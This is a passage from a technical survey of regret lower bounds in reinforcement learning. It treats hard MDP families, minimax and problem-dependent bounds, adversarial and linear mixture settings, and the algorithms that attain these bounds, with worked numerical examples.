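Jin and colleagues called the formal proof an easy exercise, but two points in it need care. The machine starts each episode in a fixed state rather than in its long-run distribution over states, and a repair near the end of an episode adds little reward because few steps remain. The waiting-state family avoids both problems, since the agent makes one risky choice per episode and success always earns reward for the same number of steps.

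Jin and colleagues also explained that their lower bound can exceed a √(HSAT) upper bound for UCB-VI because the upper bound assumes the same transition probabilities at every stage.

Chen and colleagues give a complete proof that follows the sketch more closely. In their two-state MDP, the machine starts each episode running, earns 1 per step until it breaks, and then stays broken until the reset. An ordinary action breaks it with probability 1/H. Each stage has one special action, which lowers this probability by ε₀/H². The agent may face any of A^H MDPs, one for each way of assigning special actions to stages.

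Each attempt yields only about ε₀²/H³ nats of information, since the gap is tiny and breakdowns are rare. A wrong action loses at most about ε₀/H, but the agent can make one at every stage, so an agent that has learned nothing loses order ε₀ per episode. The general case uses S/2 copies of the two-state MDP and picks one at random for each episode, so each copy gets about 2K/S episodes. The hardest ε₀ is then of order √(H³SA/K), which gives regret of order √(H³SAK) over K episodes. The waiting-state family reaches the same total with one attempt per episode, in which a wrong action loses much more, while this family allows up to H attempts with small losses.

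The constants differ far more. In the example, the explicit constants in the proof of Chen and colleagues give a regret lower bound of about 38, while the waiting-state family gives 11,200.

### Runs too short to test every triple

Theorem 9 requires K ≥ HSA, which is 1,080 episodes in the example. Zhang and colleagues state the lower bound with no condition on K, as order min{√(H³SAK), HK}, and their upper bound attains the same rate.

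Chen and colleagues prove this version for every K ≥ 1, S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3 and H ≥ 2. For larger S and H, the waiting-state family also gives it, using a technique that Auer and colleagues applied to bandits, which holds the gap ε at ¼ when K is below 2n. The learning term ε·√(2K/n) is then at most ½ and 1/n is at most 1/8, so the average regret is at least GK/4 × 3/8, which is at least HK/32.

With 100 episodes and 160 triples, the lower bound on regret is 286, and an agent that ignores its observations has regret of about 398. In a run this short, an agent leaves most triples untested. It can improve its policy in later episodes only if it finds the special triple early and recognises it from a few random outcomes.

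### Algorithms that match the bound

An algorithm can match the lower bound because variance adds up as slowly over an episode as over an unbroken run. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the variances of next-state values along an episode total at most H² on average. In the waiting-state family, nearly all of the variance comes from the leaf, where the agent's future reward is either G or 0 with about equal probability. The variance of that step is about G²/4, or 64 in the example, which is a constant fraction of the H² bound. Spreading a total variance of H²K over HSA unknowns gives regret of order √(H²K·HSA), which matches the lower bound.

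The optimal policy's expected reward per episode, v*, must also be large. Zhang and colleagues show that their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(SAH²K·v*), up to logarithms, so a family that forces regret of order √(H³SAK) must have v* of order H. A reward of 1 for every late step in the good state achieves this, with v* about 8.2 in the example.

Before 2023, several algorithms had matched the lower bound for long runs. The table, taken from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, gives the number of episodes each algorithm needs before its guarantee becomes optimal, omitting constants and logarithms.

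| Algorithm | Episodes needed | With S = 18, A = 2, H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Adv | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Adv | SAH⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁵ | 870 million |
| UCB-VI | S³AH³ | 315 million |
| MVP, original analysis | S³AH | 350,000 |
| MVP, modified in 2023 | 1 | 1 |

UCB-Adv, Q-EarlySettled-Adv and UCBMQ descend from Q-learning and store one running estimate for each state, action and stage, or 1,080 numbers in the example. UCB-VI and MVP also estimate every transition probability, which takes 19,440 numbers. These extra estimates made it hard to prove a guarantee for short runs. Earlier proofs needed far more than S² samples because they had to control an estimated transition table whose size grows like S². Zhang and colleagues separated the errors in the table from the errors in the estimated values, so their proof works when the number of samples grows only in proportion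 to S. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether an algorithm with the smaller memory can also be optimal for every K.

The table leaves out large logarithmic factors. The guarantee for the modified MVP contains the fifth power of ln(SAHK/p) under the square root, where p is the accepted probability of failure. With the guarantee's unspecified constant set to 1 and p = 0.05, the regret bound in the example drops below the trivial limit of H per episode only after about 54 billion episodes. The theorem settles how regret scales with S, A, H and K, but it doesn't predict the regret of a run of ordinary length.

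### Losses chosen by an adversary

In the waiting-state family, the rewards are fixed and known in advance, and the agent has only one transition probability to learn. Showing it every reward in the MDP after each episode would not help, so the lower bound also applies to problems in which the rewards are harder to learn.

In the hardest standard version, an adversary like the one in the bandit theorem of Auer and colleagues fixes a loss between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair in every episode before play begins. The transition probabilities are unknown but stay the same across episodes. The agent sees only the losses at the pairs it visits, and its regret is measured against the best single policy in hindsight.

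*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, November 2026) gives the first algorithm that matches the lower bound in this setting up to logarithmic factors. Li and Tsuchiya write the rate as H√(SAT), where T is the number of episodes and S counts a state once for every stage at which it can occur. In the notation used here, their S is HS and their T is K, so the rate is √(H³SAK). The best earlier guarantees, H²S√(AK) and H³√(SAK), exceed the lower bound by factors of √(HS) and H^(3/2), or about 23 and 164 in the example.

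Their algorithm works with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure lists the probability that it visits each state-action pair in an episode, and the policy's expected loss is linear in these probabilities. In each episode the algorithm picks the occupancy measure that minimises the estimated losses so far plus a penalty that discourages abrupt changes. Both the visit probabilities and the losses are uncertain, and each kind of uncertainty contributed a factor of √S, in their notation, to the regret bounds of earlier algorithms of this type.

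The uncertainty about visits comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Earlier algorithms covered these errors with the width of a confidence set, much as UCRL2 does. Li and Tsuchiya instead estimate from observed transitions how much loss the errors cause, and add that estimate to the losses the algorithm minimises. The transition estimates then need only a fixed relative accuracy. The algorithm estimates each transition's probability only once, after seeing that transition a set number of times.

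The losses are uncertain because the agent sees few of them. The usual remedy is to divide each observed loss by the probability of visiting its state-action pair, so that rarely visited pairs count for more, but that probability depends on the unknown transitions. Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm instead adds each observed loss again in every later episode, with a weight that shrinks according to how often the original policy would reach that pair, as estimated from later episodes. The weight shrinks more slowly for a pair that is hard to reach, so its loss adds up to more.

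For 18 states and 30 stages, the set number of sightings is about 9 × 10¹², times a logarithm. The guarantee therefore has a second term that doesn't grow with K but exceeds the most an agent can lose until K reaches about 2 × 10¹³ episodes. Unlike with fixed rewards, only the rate for very long runs is settled here.

*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies adversarial losses when the agent knows the transition probabilities. The best possible rate is then √(HSAT) in the layered notation, or √(H²SAK) when S counts each state once. Having to learn the transitions therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by √H, about 5.5 for episodes of 30 steps.

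## Hard families for very large state spaces

Every MDP lower bound so far grows with the number of states S. If a hundred yes-or-no facts describe the state of an environment, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. For the class of all MDPs of that size, the earlier bounds imply that regret is proportional to T in any feasible run, because T never gets near SA. Since this holds for every algorithm, the bounds don't help in choosing between algorithms. They also don't show which large environments an agent could still learn.

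If the agent knows nothing in advance about how the outcomes of different actions are related, the proofs of the earlier sections give a lower bound on regret that grows exponentially with episode length. A more useful bound needs a narrower class of environments. In one such class, the agent knows in advance how these outcomes are related, and regret depends on the number of unknown quantities instead of on S and A.

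### A repair with many switches

A linear mixture MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are linear in an unknown vector θ* with d coordinates:

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a, s′), θ*⟩.

The feature map φ assigns d known numbers to every possible transition, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. For example, suppose an agent has d simulators of its environment, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of the simulators' probabilities. The features are then the simulators' probabilities, and the agent has to learn only the d weights, however many states there are.

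*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (Chae, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hard family for this class, taken from a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues. It is the two-state repairable machine again, with breakdown probability δ, but the agent now picks its repair a from {−1, 1}^(d−1). We can think of a repair as a setting of d − 1 switches, each up (1) or down (−1), so there are 2^(d−1) different repairs.

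A repair a works with probability δ + ⟨a, θ⟩, where θ is a hidden vector whose d − 1 coordinates are each Δ/(d − 1) or −Δ/(d − 1). Each switch adds Δ/(d − 1) to this probability if it matches the sign of its coordinate of θ, and subtracts the same amount otherwise. The best repair matches every sign and works with probability δ + Δ.

The d-th coordinate of θ* accounts for the constant part δ. Chae and colleagues also rescale the coordinates so that θ* has length 1 + Δ and the features stay within the limits required for their upper bound. The upper and lower bounds therefore apply to the same class of MDPs.

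The span of this MDP is 1/(2δ + Δ), which lies between 1/(3δ) and 1/(2δ) as long as Δ is at most δ. A repair with w wrong switches loses

2wΔ·span/(d − 1)

compared with the best repair. The loss is a sum over switches, so the proof can treat the switches one at a time.

### Flipping one sign

The family has 2^(d−1) members, one for each sign vector. Pick a switch i, and pair each MDP with the neighbour that has the same hidden signs except the i-th. Call the two M and M′, and let "up" be right in M and "down" be right in M′. Write N_broken for the number of steps the machine spends broken, and U for the number of those steps at which the agent sets switch i up. The agent makes N_broken − U errors on this switch in M and U errors in M′. The transfer inequality, with M as the reference, gives

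E_M[errors] + E_M′[errors] ≥ E_M[N_broken] − T·√(KL(P_M, P_M′)/2).

An agent that usually sets the switch correctly in M usually sets it to up. Unless its observations let it distinguish M from M′, it will do the same in M′, where up is wrong.

Whatever repair the agent tries, flipping one hidden sign changes the chance of success by 2Δ/(d − 1). For δ ≤ ¼ and Δ ≤ δ/3, each attempt therefore contributes at most 8Δ²/((d − 1)²δ) nats. There are at most T attempts, so

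√(KL(P_M, P_M′)/2) ≤ (2Δ/(d − 1))·√(T/δ).

Let the machine start broken. No repair works with probability above 4δ/3, so under every algorithm the machine is broken for at least 3/7 of the steps on average. Now choose

Δ = ((d − 1)/10)·√(δ/T),

which makes the right-hand side of the divergence bound equal to 1/5. The errors on switch i in M and M′ then add up to at least (3/7 − 1/5)·T, which is more than T/5. Averaged over the whole family, the agent makes at least T/10 errors on each switch.

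It remains to add up the switches. There are d − 1 of them, and each error costs 2Δ·span/(d − 1), so

average regret ≥ Δ·span·T/5 = ((d − 1)/50)·span·√(δT).

Since δ is at least 3/(7·span), the right side is at least (d − 1)·√(span·T)/77, which is of order d√(span·T). The condition Δ ≤ δ/3 holds when T is at least 0.09·(d − 1)²/δ.

Chae and colleagues state a bound of the same order, relying on the proof of Wu and colleagues. (The inequality printed in their theorem has √(T/δ)/2025 on the right and lacks the factor d, although the order they give next to it includes the factor.)

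### A million repairs

Let d = 21, δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, which gives 20 switches and 1,048,576 repairs. The gap Δ is about 0.0006, so the best repair works with probability 0.1006 and the worst with probability 0.0994. A whole run provides at most 0.08 nats of evidence about any one hidden sign. An agent that sets the switches at random loses about 1,576 units of reward, and the proof shows that every agent has a regret of at least 941.

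The next table varies d and keeps δ and T fixed. The machine is broken for about half the run, so the agent gets about 500,000 attempts.

| d | Different repairs | Attempts per repair | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 15,600 | 237 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 488 | 472 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 | 941 |
| 41 | 1.1 trillion | 0.0000005 | 1,866 |

The number of repairs is squared from each row to the next, while the regret bound only doubles. If the million repairs in the third row were unrelated, the agent could not try each of them even once.

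These gaps are small enough to cause problems in practice. In simulations on the family with d = 8, Chae and colleagues found that the prescribed Δ made the best and worst of the 128 repairs nearly identical, so they tripled Δ to let the algorithms learn something in the time available.

### Neighbours instead of a null MDP

The bandit bound grows like √A because the agent must divide its pulls among A arms. With switches, the agent tests all d − 1 of them in every attempt, so each switch on its own behaves like a two-armed bandit with regret of order √(span·T). The losses from the switches add up, so the bound grows like d rather than √d.

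The earlier proofs compared every member of the family with a single reference that has no special action. Here each MDP has its own best action and serves as the reference for its d − 1 neighbours. It no longer matters much which of the two MDPs being compared we count visits in, because every attempt is equally informative in both.

Comparing the family with a null MDP, with θ = 0 and all repairs equally good, would give a weaker bound. The null MDP differs from each member of the family in every switch, so the divergence from it, averaged over the family, is about (d − 1)/4 times the divergence between neighbours. For that divergence to stay bounded as d grows, Δ could grow only like √d, and the regret lower bound would be of order √(d·span·T).

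### An algorithm for linear mixtures

Chae and colleagues pair the lower bound with an algorithm called UCLK-C. It estimates θ* by a regression that gives less weight to noisier transitions. To plan, it replaces the average reward with a discounted one, in which rewards count for less the later they come, and it cuts off any state value that exceeds the smallest state value by more than a cap c. The user has to supply c, which must be at least twice the span. Up to logarithms, the regret is then at most of order

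d√(cT) + c√(dT) + d^(7/4)·c·T^(1/4).

The paper summarises this bound as d√(span·T) and calls the algorithm nearly minimax optimal. This is correct when d is at least of the order of the span. When the span is larger, the middle term of the bound is the largest for long runs, and it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about √(span/d), which does not shrink as T grows. The span is larger in the paper's simulations, where d is 8 and the span is about 60.

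Although the regret bound doesn't depend on the number of states, the amount of computation does, because each round of planning calculates a value for every state. UCLK-C therefore does more to settle how much data an agent needs in a large linear mixture MDP than how to find a policy there.

The lower bound also extends to linear MDPs, where the known features depend only on the current state and action, and the unknown part depends on the next state. Neither class contains the other. In 2024, Chae and colleagues listed the gap between the best upper and lower bounds for linear MDPs without resets as an open problem.

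### A tree too deep for the episode

The waiting-state family of the previous section needs a tree that an agent can cross in a third of an episode. If the state space is too large, the tree doesn't fit. In an appendix, Domingues and colleagues handle this case by building the tree from only about A^(H/3−2) of the states and merging all the others into the two absorbing states. The rest of the proof stays the same. A constant fraction of the states in the tree are still leaves, so the number of special actions the agent has to search through is now exponential in H. For S ≥ 11, A ≥ 4 and H ≥ 6, the regret over K episodes is at least of order

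√(min{S, A^(H/3−2)}·H³AK).

Once S is larger than A^(H/3−2), it drops out of the bound, and only the exponential is left.

With four actions, the tree has 4⁸ = 65,536 states for episodes of 30 steps and 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, for episodes of 60 steps. The theorem assumes K ≥ HSA, but the proof only requires K ≥ HA times the number of states in the tree, which is about 8 million episodes for H = 30 and 16 trillion for H = 60. In shorter runs, the agent can't test most of the candidates even once, and its regret is proportional to K.

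A problem with exponentially many choices can still be learnable with modest effort. Two examples are the machine with 20 switches, which has about a million possible repairs, and Jamieson's combination lock, which has A^H action sequences. The agent learns a little about all the switches from each attempt on the machine, and it learns from a failed attempt on the lock which stage it got wrong. The tree is harder because a visit to one leaf gives the agent no information about any other leaf.

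### Transitions chosen by an adversary

The tree needs exponentially many states. If the environment can change from one episode to the next, two states per stage are enough. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for this setting. They write K for the number of steps and T for the number of episodes. In the notation used here, with H steps, K episodes, and S states and A actions at each stage, their theorem gives a regret of at least

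√((SA)^H·K)/128

for every algorithm on some sequence of MDPs, once K exceeds 4(SA)^H·ln K. In shorter runs regret is proportional to K, up to logarithmic factors.

The adversary knows the learner's algorithm. Before the first episode, it fixes the transition probabilities and losses for every episode, and both can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Within an episode, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner sees the states it visits and the losses it incurs, but not the transition probabilities.

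Wang and colleagues measure regret against the best single policy over all K episodes, which may use the full history of the current episode. That history helps here because the early states of an episode can reveal which transition probabilities are in force, whereas in an ordinary MDP it gives no advantage. In their example, two sets of transition probabilities alternate over five episodes. The best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, and the best policy that uses the history of the episode has no loss.

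In the hard family, the loss is always 1 for ending an episode in a bad state and 0 for ending in a good one, and the adversary varies only the transitions. It has a secret rule that prescribes an action for every possible history, and it draws each episode's transitions at random from a set built around that rule. Averaged over the draws, the learner sees uniformly random states before the final one, whatever it does. It ends in a good state with probability ½ + ε if all its actions followed the rule. After even one deviation the probability is ½, and the outcome doesn't show where the deviation was.

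The bandit argument gives a lower bound exponential in H. Suppose the learner already knows the whole rule except for the last action of each episode. That action depends on the entire sequence of states, and there are S^H such sequences, so the learner faces S^H separate bandits with A arms each. Each bandit gets about K/S^H episodes and contributes regret of order √(AK/S^H), for a total of order √(S^H·AK).

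Wang and colleagues get from there to √((SA)^H·K) by arguing that the learner must in effect test whole sequences of actions. Their argument combines neighbour comparisons, like those for the switches, with one hidden bit per state sequence and an average over many possible rules.

This stronger rate looks doubtful when each stage has many more states than actions, because the learner could find the rule one stage at a time. It would first look for the right opening action from a given starting state, playing at random afterwards. The right opening raises the chance of success by only ε/A^(H−1), but every episode with that starting state provides evidence, whatever states follow. The learner could then fix the opening and look for the next action. If S is at least A², the last stage needs the most episodes, and the whole search needs about S^H·A/ε², up to a factor of H and logarithms, whereas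 the stronger rate would require (SA)^H/ε². This objection doesn't rule out exponential growth, since S^H·A is also exponential in H.

With two states, two actions and 20 steps, S is smaller than A², so the objection does not apply. The theorem's threshold is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ episodes. If the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, the corresponding threshold would be SAH, or 80 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Letting an adversary choose only the losses would not change the rate for long runs, as Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm in the previous section shows. The exponential threshold comes entirely from letting the transitions change between episodes.

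Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is of order √((SA)^H·K), up to logarithms. Earlier guarantees had an extra term for the total amount by which the transitions change, which is proportional to K when the adversary changes them in every episode. The new algorithm avoids this term by estimating the loss of each of the (SA)^H complete trajectories instead of estimating the transitions.

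### How much structure is enough

Every finite MDP is a linear mixture MDP with one coordinate for each combination of state, action and next state, as He, Zhou and Gu (2020) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*. The dimension d is then S²A, so the linear mixture assumption does not by itself make an environment learnable. For discounted MDPs, they compare an algorithm for linear mixtures, whose regret bound is of order d√T, with their own tabular algorithm, whose bound is of order √(SAT) when T is large. Both orders leave out the dependence on the discount factor. With d = S²A, the linear bound becomes S²A√T, which is 200 times larger than the tabular bound for 20 states and 5 actions.

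So d must be small compared with the size of the table, and the exact features φ must be known before learning starts, because the guarantee for UCLK-C assumes that they are. The adversarial family has small tables, but the agent has no assurance that what it learns about the transitions in one episode will hold in the next. In all of these families, exploration is practical only when one observation is evidence about many situations that the agent has not yet tried.

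## Regret on one fixed MDP

The √T lower bounds use a different hard MDP for each horizon T, with a gap that shrinks as T grows, so they don't describe the regret curve of any single MDP. In a fixed MDP the gap is constant, and regret can grow as slowly as ln T.

In a bandit where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, the best algorithms have a regret of about 4.9·ln T for large T. The table compares this with √T/16, the lower bound from the averaging proof for two-armed bandits.

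| Pulls T | Hardest gap for that T | Minimax guarantee at that gap | Regret on the fixed bandit (gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 6 | 45 |
| 1 million | 0.00025 | 63 | 68 |
| 100 million | 0.000025 | 625 | 90 |
| 10 billion | 0.0000025 | 6,250 | 113 |

The third column uses a different bandit in each row. Making the run a hundred times longer multiplies the minimax lower bound by ten and adds 23 to the regret on the fixed bandit. The true worst case in the first row is higher than the bound of 6. The last column gives the leading term of the regret for long runs, which can be far off in short ones. At T = 100 that term is 23, although an agent that always pulls the worse arm has a regret of only 10.

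### Why the agent has to keep testing

An agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret on this bandit, so the lower bound has to exclude such algorithms, usually by requiring that an algorithm also do reasonably well on other MDPs. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) calls an algorithm consistent on a class of MDPs if its regret on every MDP in the class grows more slowly than T^η for every η > 0. Always pulling arm 1 is not consistent, because its regret is proportional to T wherever arm 2 is better.

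Call the bandit M, and let M′ be the same bandit except that arm 2 pays with some probability m′ above 0.6. An agent that only pulls arm 1 sees exactly the same thing in both, but the best arm is different. Let E be the event that the agent pulls arm 2 more than T/2 times. This event costs at least 0.1·T/2 in M, and its complement costs at least (m′ − 0.6)·T/2 in M′. A consistent algorithm has regret below T^η in both for large T, so P_M(E) and P_M′(E^c) are both at most a constant times T^(η−1). By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, they add up to at least ½·exp(−KL(P_M, P_M′)). Taking logarithms gives

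KL(P_M, P_M′) ≥ (1 − η)·ln T − constant.

The two bandits differ only at arm 2, so the divergence is E_M[N_2]·kl(0.5, m′). Since we can take η arbitrarily small and m′ arbitrarily close to 0.6, the agent must pull arm 2 at least ln T/kl(0.5, 0.6) times on average, to leading order. This is about 49·ln T pulls, or 677 when T is one million. Each pull adds 0.1 to the regret, which gives the 4.9·ln T.

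The logarithm appears because an agent that wrongly abandons arm 2 in M′ incurs regret proportional to T. In M′, there is a probability of roughly exp(−n·kl(0.5, m′)) that the first n pulls of arm 2 look like pulls of an arm with mean 0.5. To keep its expected regret small, the agent must reduce this probability to about 1/T, which takes about ln T / kl(0.5, m′) pulls.

### The bound as an optimisation problem

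In an MDP, a state-action pair is optimal if some optimal policy keeps returning to it forever. Boone and Maillard define a confusing MDP M′ for M by two main conditions: it agrees with M at every optimal pair, and no policy is optimal in both. (In addition, anything that can happen in M must be possible in M′, which keeps the divergence finite.) They prove that a consistent algorithm must satisfy

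Σ E_M[N(s, a)]·KL_{s,a}(M, M′) ≥ ln T, to leading order,

for every confusing M′, where KL_{s,a} is the divergence between the two MDPs' rewards and next states at (s, a).

The event E is harder to choose here because the optimal policies of M and M′ may share most of their state-action pairs. Boone and Maillard count visits to the pairs that are optimal in M′ but cause regret in M. A consistent agent rarely visits these pairs in M but must visit them on a constant fraction of its steps in M′, since avoiding them would mean repeatedly choosing suboptimal actions.

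Now write μ(s, a) for the expected number of visits divided by ln T, and Δ(s, a) for the Bellman gap, which is the regret from one visit. Long-run regret is at least K(M)·ln T, where K(M) is the smallest value of

Σ μ(s, a)·Δ(s, a)

over all μ ≥ 0 that satisfy

Σ μ(s, a)·KL_{s,a}(M, M′) ≥ 1 for every confusing M′.

The problem is to find the cheapest set of tests that rules out every confusing MDP. In a bandit it splits into one problem per arm, because the cheapest confusing bandit for each worse arm raises that arm alone to just above the best mean m*. The solution is

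K = Σ (m* − m_a)/kl(m_a, m*), summed over the worse arms.

Lai and Robbins proved this lower bound in 1985 and gave algorithms that attain it. For arms near ½, each term is about 1/(2Δ), so halving a gap doubles the regret from that arm. If the best arm always gives reward 1, then m* is 1, no bandit is confusing, and K is 0.

The waiting-state family from the episodic section shows how long a run must be before this formula applies. If the 160 success probabilities are the only unknowns, the MDP behaves like a bandit with 160 arms. With the gap of 0.014 from that example, the formula gives about 90,500·ln K for K episodes. For 100,000 episodes that is more than a million, but an agent that ignores its observations has a regret of only 22,300. The formula's value falls below that agent's regret only after about six million episodes. Before then, the minimax bound is more useful.

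### When every policy reaches every state

Burnetas and Katehakis extended the result in 1997 to MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting all the states. An earlier extension from 1988 had treated each policy as an arm. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions would then have 95 trillion arms, whereas Burnetas and Katehakis needed only 100 indices, one for each state-action pair.

Their formula has the same shape as the one for bandits. For each pair (s, a) that causes regret, let C(s, a) be the smallest divergence needed to change the reward and next-state distributions at that pair alone so that the action becomes better than the optimal one:

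r′(s, a) + Σ p′(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) > ρ* + h(s).

Then K(M) is the sum of Δ(s, a)/C(s, a).

On the repairable machine from the first section, each patch loses 1/3. Patching would be the better choice only if its success probability rose from 0.1 to above 0.2, a change with a divergence of 0.037 nats. A reward of 1/3 for patching would also make up the difference, but that change has a divergence of at least about 0.41. So K(M) is about 9.1, and over a million steps a consistent agent patches at least about 377 times and loses about 126.

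The formula has no term for the travel needed to reach each state, because an agent playing well visits every state anyway and can test inferior actions while it is there. Boone and Maillard show that the same formula holds if just one optimal policy keeps returning to all the states.

### Why inverse gaps give the wrong answer

The formulas above suggest that regret is roughly ln T times the sum of 1/Δ(s, a) over all the actions that cause regret. This rule of thumb can overestimate or underestimate regret in episodic problems where an optimal policy never reaches some states.

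*A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2021) adds a dynamics constraint to the optimisation problem. The planned visits to a state at one stage must equal the expected arrivals from the stage before. Without this constraint, the plan with the least regret could include visits to a remote state but omit the earlier visits needed to reach it.

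Their example is a binary tree that the agent descends once per episode. Suppose it has 1,023 states in ten levels, with four actions at each of the 512 leaves. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0, except that one action at one leaf has mean ε. The agent knows the tree but not the rewards. It can take a wrong turn at any of the nine states on the way to the good leaf, or choose one of three wrong actions there, and each of these 12 mistakes loses ε in expected reward. Every other gap in the tree is zero, because no action after a wrong turn changes the expected reward. The sum of inverse gaps is therefore 12/ε, and the optimisation without the dynamics constraint gives 24/ε.

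But any of the 2,044 actions at the other leaves could be the best one. Testing one takes a whole episode, and the agent loses ε by taking the wrong turn to get there. With the dynamics constraint, the bound is at least SA/ε = 4,092/ε, which is 170 times larger. Xu, Ma and Du had already proved a lower bound of this size for the same tree and gave an algorithm that matches it up to powers of H.

The sum of inverse gaps can also be far too large. Give one action in the other half of the tree a mean reward of κ = 1. The best policy now goes there, and the agent only has to learn that nothing in the first half comes close to 1. It never needs to find the action worth ε. The bound of Tirinzoni and colleagues is at most 12·SA/κ, or about 49,000, however small ε is, while the sum of inverse gaps is at least 11/ε and grows without limit as ε shrinks. They confirmed that an algorithm can benefit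 from this by proving a regret bound for UCB-VI of order

(H⁴SA/Γ)·ln K,

where Γ is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best one. In this tree, Γ is 1 − ε.

*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) explains the same point with a car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. Steering after that can slightly change how bad the crash is, but a learner doesn't need to find out how. It only needs to learn to stop at red lights, which it does quickly because the loss from not stopping is large. The paper replaces each gap by a return gap, which also takes into account the regret already incurred on the way to the state. If the first mistake loses 0.5 and a second one loses a further 0.001, the return gap of the second is about 0.25.

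Dann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of StrongEuler, an existing optimistic algorithm, in terms of these return gaps. For deterministic transitions they prove a lower bound of similar form, but it is smaller by a factor of H² and has fewer terms. The missing terms belong to state-action pairs that an optimal policy visits but that the agent can also reach after a mistake. Optimistic algorithms can incur this extra regret. In one MDP, regret of order ln K/ε is possible, but any optimistic algorithm whose confidence level depends on K has regret of order S·ln K/ε.

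The rule of thumb holds, up to factors of H, when optimal policies reach every state. Tirinzoni et al. and Dann et al. each prove a version of this. Tirinzoni et al. assume throughout that all optimal policies visit the states with the same probabilities. Their bound also covers algorithms with a weaker guarantee than consistency. If the regret is only known to stay below a constant times K^α on every MDP, the bound is multiplied by 1 − α, so it halves for an algorithm with a √K guarantee.

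### Travel in an unbroken run

When there are no resets, the agent has to travel to whatever it wants to test and then travel back. Boone and Maillard solved this case for every MDP with a finite diameter. Their constant K(M) comes from the same optimisation problem with one more constraint, which is that the planned visits must balance at every state:

Σ μ(s, a), summed over actions a, = Σ p(s | s′, a′)·μ(s′, a′), summed over all pairs (s′, a′).

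An agent makes nearly T visits to optimal pairs and only about ln T to all the others, so the optimal visits would obscure any balance at the scale of ln T. The proof therefore merges each connected group of optimal states into a single state. The remaining visits must balance in the smaller MDP, and Boone and Maillard show that any such balance extends to the original MDP without adding regret.

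Their example has two states, deterministic moves, and rewards of 0 or 1. In state 1 the agent can stay, which gives reward 1 with probability 2/3, or go to state 2, which gives reward 1 with probability 1/3. From state 2 it can only return, which gives reward 1 with probability 2/3. Staying is optimal, and each round trip loses 1/3 in expected reward compared with staying. The return move has a gap of zero, so without the balance constraint the agent could sample it as often as it liked without regret. It would then only need to test whether the outward move's reward probability is below 2/3, and K would be about 1.4.

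With the constraint, the agent gets only one sample of the return move for each trip. The confusing MDP that is hardest to rule out therefore changes both moves, raising their success probabilities to about 0.54 and 0.80. Ruling it out takes 7.7·ln T trips instead of 4.3·ln T, which is about 106 trips in a million steps, and K(M) rises to about 2.6.

The agent must also keep testing redundant optimal actions. Suppose both arms of a bandit give reward 1 with probability 0.6 and reward 0 otherwise. Neither arm causes regret, yet a consistent algorithm can't settle on arm 1. If it pulled arm 2 only C·ln T times on average, the earlier argument, applied to a bandit in which arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 + δ, would require C·kl(0.6, 0.6 + δ) ≥ 1 for every small δ > 0. No constant C satisfies this, because the divergence goes to zero with δ. Boone and Maillard prove the same for MDPs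 and call it co-exploration. The expected number of visits to every optimal pair must grow faster than any multiple of ln T, provided the class contains MDPs in which that pair's reward is slightly higher.

Moving between equally good regions of an MDP usually loses some reward. These losses need not affect the leading term, because the agent can make a few long visits instead of many short ones. For the same reason, a penalty for changing arms in a bandit does not affect K. Agrawal and colleagues proved this in 1988, and Boone and Maillard recover it from their formula.

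### Computing the constant and attaining it

The agent must first find the plan with the least regret. Even checking a given plan μ can be very hard, because the agent must make sure that no confusing MDP has a weighted divergence below 1. Boone and Maillard prove this by a reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items stays within a weight limit and reaches a given total value. They build a ring of small blocks of states, one for each item, and give each block two versions. Switching a block to its second version raises the average reward in line with the item's value and the divergence in line with its weight. A confusing MDP that the plan fails to rule out then corresponds to a set of items that stays within the weight limit and reaches the required value.

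Finding such an MDP is NP-complete, and checking a plan is coNP-complete. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that computing K(M) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, but its two hardness theorems don't establish that. The reduction relies on each block having exactly two versions, so the class of MDPs is discrete. Boone and Maillard leave open whether the problem is still hard for convex classes, such as the class of all MDPs with given states and actions. Their hardness result therefore doesn't cover the ordinary learning problem, in which the agent has no prior knowledge.

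The bound is tight. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret is K(M)·ln T plus terms that grow more slowly, for every MDP with a finite diameter and under mild conditions on the class. The algorithm uses its data to estimate the exploration plan with the least regret, and follows that plan when it lacks evidence. It also revisits all the optimal regions often enough for co-exploration, and otherwise plays the policy that looks best.

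The plan is hard to estimate because K(M) is discontinuous. For example, if the two arms of a bandit pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.6 − δ, then K is about 0.48/δ, which is 48 for δ = 0.01 and 480 for δ = 0.001. If the arms are exactly equal, K is 0. An agent with finite data cannot distinguish a tie from an arbitrarily small gap, so if it computed K for its estimated MDP, the result could be far off. Boone's algorithm instead uses a regularised version of K(M), which the agent can estimate to any accuracy it needs.

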